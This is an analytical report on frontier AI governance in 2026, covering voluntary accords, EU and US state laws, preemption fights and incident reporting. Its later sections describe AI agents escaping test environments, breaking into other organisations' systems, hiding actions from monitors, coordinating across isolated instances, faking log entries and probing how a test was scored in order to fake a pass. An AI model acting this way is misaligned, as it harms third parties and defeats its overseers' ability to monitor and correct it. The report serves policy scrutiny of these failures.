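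The accord also has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding, but Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in the sceptical Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

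Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. Its other members include FTC chair Andrew Ferguson. The group coordinates federal AI policy and the government's dealings with AI companies, and reports to Trump and his chief of staff. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing in the published material that gave the group a role in enforcing the accord. Clayton said it would look at existing law and what Congress could do. He pointed to finance, where regulators developed risk models with the industry.

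The group has at least got the companies to accept deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), officials met the signatories on 3 December. The companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how they would introduce their controls, all by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim to" have its board committee review compliance by the same date.

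In early December none of these deadlines had passed, so the accord had produced plans but no audits. The deadlines make the accord easier to judge than the 2023 commitments, because it will be clear whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year. It will be much harder to tell whether the auditor is independent and competent.

### The pauses of 2026

Besides signing documents, developers stopped work several times in 2026, mostly after their AI agents had broken out of test environments. Much of this work was reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well.

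| Company and date of announcement or report | What stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Resumed after two weeks |
| OpenAI, 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Stayed on hold while OpenAI did smaller training runs and tests |
| Anthropic, 31 August | Outside cyber evaluations, and training in higher-risk environments | The training pause lasted several weeks |
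| OpenAI, 25 September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI, 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelved it |

Anthropic described its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the shelved model did not reliably stay within the limits OpenAI had set for it.

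OpenAI paused frontier model training for 11 days from 20 September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and barred internet access during frontier training before resuming.

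OpenAI alone decided that its security overhaul was enough to resume training. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether they could exploit one with more effort. It announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after the event. The day before, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had published weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

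### Restraint or damage control?

OpenAI had promised to slow or stop development when it could not make a system safe enough. It says it "put this commitment into action" after the Hugging Face break-in, and it presents the August pause as proof that its promises work. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI then shut down the service that ran its training environments, but the damage had already been done.

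The second reason OpenAI gave for slowing down in August was evidence that Astra might be Critical. A safety framework should produce this kind of pause. But the evidence arrived within weeks of the break-in, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the evidence alone would have caused the pause.

The later cases are better evidence of real restraint. OpenAI stopped training on 20 September, days before it told the public, because of an escape it had caught itself. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence, because it gave up a planned product over test results rather than an accident. But politicians, journalists and regulators were already watching the company closely when it made both decisions, and a developer under less scrutiny might have chosen differently.

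The frameworks were also weakest on the danger of agents getting out of control, which happened at several companies in 2026 and caused most of the trouble. OpenAI's 2025 framework put agents' ability to act alone for long periods, copy themselves or undermine safeguards in "research categories", which did not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. Google DeepMind set thresholds for models acting against their developers' wishes, but called them exploratory and set no acceptable level of risk for them. Stelling and colleagues found in 2025 that developers mostly offered research plans for such dangers instead of safeguards.

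The pauses show that developers can stop quickly and will sometimes accept setbacks to do so, but not that a company will stop before its first serious failure. The longest training pauses of known length lasted weeks, and OpenAI noted that its August pause did not halt all research.

### Should the rules stay voluntary?

The best argument for voluntary rules is speed. OpenAI shut down its training service on the day it linked its agents to the attack, faster than any legislature could have reacted. But companies can be slower to carry out a pledge than to sign it. The first deadlines under the White House Accord fall three months after the signing ceremony, and the companies did not set them until December.

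Developers also know their models better than anyone else, and rules that outsiders write can be too vague to use. The 2023 commitments, for example, included "empowering trust and safety teams", which Wang and colleagues had great difficulty scoring. But developers also have the most to lose from a delay. Clayton's example from finance suggests that government and industry can write standards together without leaving the final decision to the industry.

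Adaptability is harder to judge, because a company can use it to update its rules or to weaken them. In 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework and into other policies, and began studying whether models deliberately do badly on tests. A law from 2023 might have locked in an outdated list of dangers. But Stelling and colleagues found revisions that weakened companies' rules without a clear justification, and without a record of changes that would let outsiders tell whether the rules had improved. Developers could fix much of this easily by publishing their reasons for each change and waiting a few months before any weaker rule takes effect.

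The most serious objection is that breaking a voluntary promise carries no penalty. Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful (CityNews, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Defenders of self-regulation can answer that a company loses the trust of its customers and staff when it breaks a promise. But that happens only if they find out, and both scoring studies had to rely on what the companies chose to publish.

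Legislators have started to set penalties for breaking these promises. California's 2025 law lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues consider it unclear what would count as a violation. Such a fine is small for a company the size of OpenAI. The penalty also gives developers a reason to write vaguer frameworks, since it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to act "as appropriate".

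## Which binding rules apply to frontier developers, and who should make them?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws written for frontier developers. These laws make binding much of what developers had promised in their safety frameworks. Developers must assess severe dangers, publish what they do about them and report serious failures. The United Kingdom has no such law, and its AI Security Institute tests models only with the developers' agreement.

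### The EU's two levels of duty

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the Union, wherever the company is based. Its duties for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, but models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. Article 53 requires the developer of every general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, as Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* explains. The developer must also give companies that build on the model the information they need to use it properly.

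Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its hardware from attack. They must also notify the European Commission once they know they are developing such a model, so the Act applies to them before release. A developer can try to show that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can extend the duties to a dangerous model below it. This flexibility partly answers the objection that compute is a poor measure of danger.

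The Act does not define how much risk reduction is enough. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Developers that sign the Code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign must still comply, and have to show this in some other way. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant developers have signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. In 2025 xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. Even under the Code, developers largely decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable, as they do in their voluntary frameworks.

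The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules and has been able to use its full powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these powers as steps to take in order of severity. The last step can include restricting a model or taking it off the European market. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

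### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. All of them must tell the state about critical safety incidents and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliated companies, must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change to it within 30 days. They must also send summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally to the state. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

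SB 53 sets no safety standard of its own and only holds large developers to the frameworks they publish. Those frameworks must address the risks of internal use, including models that get around their developer's controls. European law covers these risks less clearly. Several of the escapes of 2026 happened inside companies, with models that no customer was using.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it in 2026 to bring it close to California's law, with the same thresholds for compute and revenue. The Act sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California does, and it creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Large developers must register with this office, which can write more detailed rules and has no counterpart in California.

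| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All general-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue |
| Main duties | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary; above the threshold also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Release reports and incident reports; for large developers also a safety framework | Safety framework, release reports, incident reports and registration |
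| Enforcer | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general, alongside the new office |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

### Two developers under three laws

Suppose two developers offer their models in all three places. Developer A trained its model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and earns $300 million a year. Developer B used 2 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly seven times as many, and earns $600 million.

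| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for all general-purpose models | Yes | Yes |
| EU duties for systemic risk | Yes | Yes |
| California's duties for all frontier developers | No | Yes |
| California's duties for large developers | No | Yes |
| New York's duties | No | Yes |
| 3% of turnover | $9 million | $18 million |

Developer A has to follow only the European rules. It could still face a fine of €15 million, because that is more than 3% of its turnover. If its training methods were unusually efficient, its model might be as capable as B's, but neither state's law would apply.

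Suppose B earned $400 million instead. New York's law would no longer cover it. California would still require release reports and incident reports, but not a safety framework. The state could not fine B for ignoring its remaining duties, because SB 53's fines apply only to large developers. If B were a subsidiary, its parent's revenue would also count toward the revenue threshold.

### Are the fines large enough?

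For a company that earns $50 billion a year, the highest EU fine is

0.03 × $50 billion = $1.5 billion

The European fine is about 11 days' revenue. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is about ten minutes' revenue, so the state would have to prove 1,500 separate violations to match the European figure.

The difference matters most when caution is expensive. Suppose the company expects to lose $500 million if it delays a model to finish safety tests. Considering only money, a possible fine of $1.5 billion makes the delay worthwhile if the chance of being fined is more than one in three. A fine of $1 million would not, even if it were certain.

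However, 3% is a ceiling, and the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of a violation. It has not yet fined any developer under these rules. Developers may worry more about its power to restrict a model, since losing European customers could cost them far more than a fine. California's law may also have effects beyond its penalties, because employees, investors and journalists can compare a company's published framework with its behaviour.

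### Europe's first enforcement steps

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, as Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the office had asked developers how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored the models after release.

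The office then turned to the agents that had escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments, and on 6 November it asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the companies had filed incident reports, but that Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, though it could wait until January 2027. The Commission has confirmed only the requests for information.

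It isn't clear that the Act covers these incidents. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not tests under real-world conditions. Some legal experts therefore think it does not apply here. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the Act applies once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, which he said had happened with Hugging Face.

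The official's reading fits the purpose of the exemption, which is to let companies experiment without affecting anyone else. An agent that attacks another company's servers does affect others. But the exemption's wording depends on when a model goes on the market, and OpenAI could argue that an escape does not put a model on the market. The Commission would have an easier case if the model was already on the market when it escaped, or if the company had neglected duties that apply before release. Bloomberg's sources suggest something like the second possibility, saying the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

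### How the Trump administration has opposed state laws

In the United States, federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Lawyers call both preemption. A federal "floor" sets minimum requirements and lets states go further, while a "ceiling" prevents them from doing so.

Congress has twice declined to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. A second attempt, attached to the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

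President Trump then turned to an executive order, which in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC sought comments on a draft statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president cannot abolish state laws by order. His organisation says that the FTC has no power to preempt them.

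Butler is probably right that an executive order cannot preempt state law by itself. But the administration can pressure a state without winning in court. The Justice Department and Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's law, which dealt with AI used in decisions such as hiring, and in May the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court had ruled. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, since Colorado had already postponed the law in 2025.

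Utah is a clearer example because it involved a frontier bill. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google employee, proposed HB 286, with thresholds like California's. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and let employees sue employers that punished them for exposing problems. The bill passed a House committee without opposition. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) says the bill died in the Senate, while *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) says Fiefia withdrew it.

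The letter had no legal force. If it stopped the bill, that was because Utah's Republican leaders did not want to defy a Republican president, which is not a concern in California or New York. The letter did Fiefia little harm with voters. In June he won 69.5% of the vote in a primary against a sitting state senator, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

### From a three-year freeze to a permanent bar

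In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support the bill. The draft would have stopped states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use them. In exchange, developers earning more than $500 million would have had federal duties similar to those California imposes.

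Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" under the draft, though the bill did not distinguish this from preemption. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, objected that technology companies would use the freeze in court against other state laws. Their worry was reasonable because the line between developing a model and deploying it is often unclear. For instance, a rule that a chatbot must not encourage self-harm applies to a product in use, but a company may have to retrain the model to comply.

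In July Obernolte and Trahan moved the frontier rules into a separate bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Section 9(b) bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. This is narrower than the freeze, so California's law on publishing training-data summaries, which the June draft would have displaced, would probably survive. But the bar has no end date, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that it is aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

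For the largest developers, the bill is in some ways stricter than California's law. A federal official would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which California mostly leaves to the companies. Fines could reach $1 million per day for each violation, so a year-long violation could cost $365 million, compared with $1 million under California's law. State attorneys general could choose to receive reports and bring cases themselves. The bill would also require outside audits and let the government issue emergency orders.

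Section 9 of the bill sets no starting date for its bar on state laws, so the bar would presumably apply at once, while developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, quoted by Capitol Releases, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but wanted state laws to remain until their federal replacements were ready.

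Another gap is that federal law would not require developers like A in the example above to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks, and no state could. The federal duties begin at 10²⁶ operations, but the bar on state rules applies to AI developers of any size. The official in charge could raise the compute threshold but not lower it to include A. Developer B might also avoid having to publish a framework, because the bill counts a developer as large only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years.

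On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version in which section 9(b) would let state laws stand if they were more protective than the federal one, so states could fill these gaps. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add rules on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building more capable ones. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not published the full text by the end of November.

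If federal law sets a floor, courts need a way to decide which law is more protective. Suppose a state demands faster incident reports than federal law but from fewer companies. A court that compared the laws duty by duty might keep the state deadline, but one that compared them as a whole might not. Congress could avoid this comparison by requiring developers to obey both laws unless that is impossible. Butler similarly suggested at a panel in December that ordinary rules on conflicting laws could settle direct disagreements once federal law was strong enough.

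### The case for one national standard

The technology industry's argument is mostly about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated that preempting state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate therefore depends heavily on CCIA's assumptions about adoption. It also covers state AI laws in general. States enacted 131 of these in 2025, but only three states have frontier laws, so the estimate is a poor measure of what SB 53 costs.

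Matt Schruers, who leads CCIA, told the December panel that states' requirements can conflict. For example, some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data they could use to do it. He also worried that states would define AI products differently, and that small businesses would suffer most. These are real problems for a company that sells software in 50 states, but they are less serious for frontier developers, because California and New York use the same thresholds and apply most of their duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The problem could grow if many more states wrote their own laws.

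A better reason for national rules is that the risks extend beyond any one state. A model that helped someone attack a power grid would endanger people in every state, including those that had no say in California's law. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and specialist model testers that no state can match. Even Fiefia said at the panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. That is hard to reconcile with his own bill, unless he means that states should act until Congress does.

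Supporters of a single standard also cite competition with China. According to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the June draft, warned against letting "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" put the United States behind China. Publishing a safety framework is unlikely to slow a large developer much. A future state law that delayed releases could, and one state's legislature would then be deciding how quickly models are released across the country.

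### The case for the states

States have acted faster than Congress. California's SB 53 had been in force for more than eight months when Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that he had not yet seen a serious AI bill reach the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its escaped agents in November, while the European Commission was still asking questions.

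Fiefia also defends states as "laboratories of democracy", which can try different approaches for Congress to copy. This works only partly for frontier models, because a developer usually releases the same model everywhere, so nobody can compare accidents in California with accidents in Texas to see which law works better. States can still learn whether a duty produces useful information, and whether New York's specialist office obtains more from developers than California does without one. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, notes that the draft federal bill's frontier rules already seem to draw on the laws of all three states.

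Congress's history of inaction is also a reason to distrust a ceiling. If federal rules became outdated, states could not replace them, and Congress would have to find the time and votes to act again. Fiefia thought even a temporary freeze was too long, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". A slow Congress would do less harm under a floor, but developers would still have to follow several rulebooks and would get less of the uniformity they want.

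### Lobbying and election money

Liccardo said at the same September event that both large developers and safety advocates support disclosure rules and outside audits. Much of the lobbying is therefore about who writes the rules and how strict they are. Two industry groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the June draft. CCIA has also fought state bills one at a time. In May it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it.

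Unions and consumer groups opposed the draft's preemption clause. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan not to support a ban on state laws. Five months later she moved to supporting a federal floor, though by then the election result had given her other reasons to do so.

The developers are divided. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that favours a single light national standard, announced that it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. The network campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and later, in February 2026, gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who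 favour AI safeguards. Meta funded its own committees to influence state elections. Both dollar figures date from before the main campaign season, so they understate what each side had to spend.

Anthropic's donation fits its stated beliefs, but it could also help the company commercially. Anthropic would spend little to comply with rules that resemble its existing practices, while a less careful rival may have to spend more. Brockman's side likewise has a sincere argument about innovation and a direct financial interest. Attempts at preemption failed in 2025 despite their backers' money and a friendly White House.

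### What the midterms changed

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. From January they will control the committees, where they can choose which bills get a hearing and compel executives to testify and hand over documents. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review. The National Law Review also expects a federal limit on how strict state laws can be to become far less likely, since Democratic proposals mostly set minimum federal rules that states can exceed.

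The Democrats' majorities are too small to pass a law over determined opposition. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join all 56 Democrats. Trump can also veto bills until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. His administration has opposed binding safety rules, and it can keep suing states without Congress's consent. Democrats also disagree among themselves about licensing, liability and taxes.

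These limits create a problem for Trahan. A floor makes her bill more attractive to the new House majority, but losing Obernolte's support would make it harder to find Republican votes in the Senate or avoid a veto. One way around this is to attach AI rules to a bill the president needs, such as the annual defence bill. A serious incident or a change in Republican opinion could also change the vote count. In an October survey, 66% of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI.

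If Congress passes nothing, the state laws remain in force, which suits their supporters better than it suits the industry. Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Some of these states may now write their own frontier laws. Schruers expected some federal movement in the new Congress but doubted it would be comprehensive, and Butler did not expect a bill to be signed within a year.

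## Did the public find out in time when AI agents broke into other companies' systems?

The public learned of one large break-in within days, but of several others only after months. In each case, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks largely on their own, got into other organisations' systems while their developers were testing or training them. Several laws now require developers to file incident reports with an authority when a model causes harm, escapes control or comes close to either. Most of these laws would have revealed little about the break-ins of 2026.

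### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had tried to keep the agents off the internet, but they got online, and between 11 and 13 July hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI published the dates in a technical report on 26 August. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected odd activity. Staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test could continue. After a second alert on 5 July, they found an internal system that agents had taken over with administrator rights. OpenAI took the system offline, made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

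Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. A third alert, on 19 July, led OpenAI to discover on 20 July that the agents were probably its own. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

OpenAI therefore disclosed the breach quickly once it knew about it, and most of the delay came earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response. Its responders had found the evidence by 5 July, but the leaders of incident response did not yet understand that the agents were working together.

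### The other incidents

| Incident | Date | Developer aware | Affected party told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents use other people's Hugging Face accounts | 26 May | Staff noticed unauthorised internet access at about that time | Unknown | By 26 August |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | Unknown | 10 September | Before 2 October |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Found the attack itself; learned the source on 20 July | Attack on 16 July, source on 21 July |
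| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
| Google's incident | May | Unknown | Unknown | September, after a press report |
| Meta's incident | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By mid-September |

The Australian government learned of the June intrusion into the Medicare portal 84 days after it happened. According to Cumhuriyet's *ABD, yapay zeka şirketlerinden yetkisiz sistem ihlallerini talep etti*, three House Democrats complained that OpenAI's agent had reached confidential data there and that the company had not given timely notice. OpenAI (2026) had announced on 28 July that its agents had used a few accounts on other services and that it would keep notifying the services' owners, but Australia did not hear until more than six weeks later. A legal deadline for notification would have helped more than better monitoring if OpenAI already knew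 about the intrusion, but if it had not yet found it, it needed better monitoring.

Anthropic disclosed three breaches nine days after OpenAI's announcement. In each case a Claude model reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and got into a real organisation's systems, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs*. House Democrats led by Rep. Greg Casar of Texas and a colleague complained in a letter to the Speaker of the House that Anthropic had failed to detect the attacks for months.

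Other incidents may remain unknown outside the companies. Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) called both companies' replies to his questions insufficient because neither had released its logs. Anthropic also had not told him how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised environment in the past year, or whether it had disclosed those events to anyone. The three House Democrats later asked OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Musk's company to provide a complete list of such incidents by 2 October.

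### What METR and Redwood could establish

OpenAI invited the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research to study the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

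In July OpenAI told the public that the agents had been looking for the test's solutions. METR concluded from the investigation that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fake a pass. Many had unknowingly been given impossible tasks. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the agents' main reason for breaking in.

The investigators also got better data over time. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later added nearly 1,200 from a broader search, and METR estimates that the final set covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board.

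But OpenAI set the questions and the period, which formally ran from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says the agreement did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how far the damage went, or how good OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were. The outside investigators therefore could not check when OpenAI should have noticed the problem. The dates above for what OpenAI knew come only from OpenAI.

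METR disclosed other limits. The transcripts were so long that it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them. The model made errors, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the researchers. At least 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked. All the fakes METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out more convincing ones.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of its scope and terms. METR states that it disclosed in the report any removal important to its conclusions. It took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credit. It also admits that it knew while drafting that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of its choices. METR stands by its findings, but an investigator with a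 legal right of entry would not have this worry. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, asks for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States.

### What the law counts as an incident

California's SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first two are theft of or tampering with model weights, and loss of control of a model, if either causes death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

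New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows these definitions. The EU's Code of Practice is broader because it includes serious cybersecurity breaches even if no one is hurt.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
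| Who receives the report | California's Office of Emergency Services | The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| In force during the incidents | Yes | No, starts January 2027 | Yes, for companies that signed |

If OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, it announced the attack publicly before any of the three reporting deadlines that might have applied. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, so California's law required a report only if the fourth definition applied. The agents did get around OpenAI's controls, and some faked their records. But Greenblatt writes that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and OpenAI could argue that they were trying to fool an automated scorer. If the definition did apply, the report was due on 4 August. New York's deadline would have been 23 July. The EU Code covers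 the attack more clearly, with a deadline of 25 July, although OpenAI might invoke the AI Act's exemption for research. That argument would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the activity and was not just an internal prototype.

The 5 July alert is a more useful test. If the law had required a report on the takeover of OpenAI's internal system, New York's deadline would have been 8 July and the EU's 10 July, both before the attack on Hugging Face. California's would have been 20 July, a week after the attack ended. An authority that received a report by 8 July could have asked OpenAI why it had resumed testing. But California's and New York's definitions probably do not cover such a takeover, and the EU Code covers it only if it counts as a serious breach.

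Neither state law would probably have required OpenAI to report the Medicare portal intrusion, because it caused no known injuries. The EU Code might have required a report within five days of OpenAI learning what its agent had done, but OpenAI could question whether that duty covers an intrusion in Australia. Even a report filed on time would have gone to Brussels. None of these rules requires a developer to tell the organisation whose systems its agent entered, though that organisation most needs to know so it can check its records and close the security gap.

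Anthropic's breaches look much the same under the state laws. They were probably reportable under the EU Code, but nobody can tell whether Anthropic was late without knowing when it learned of them. If Google knew in May that its model had caused a serious breach, its EU deadline passed by 5 June, months before the public heard. Meta never signed the Code, so it has to follow only the AI Act, which requires reports "without undue delay". The Act's definition of a serious incident lists deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights, but not break-ins as such.

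All these deadlines start when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly can report later. A reporting law also needs to require monitoring, or at least penalize developers for missing incidents that a competent company would have noticed.

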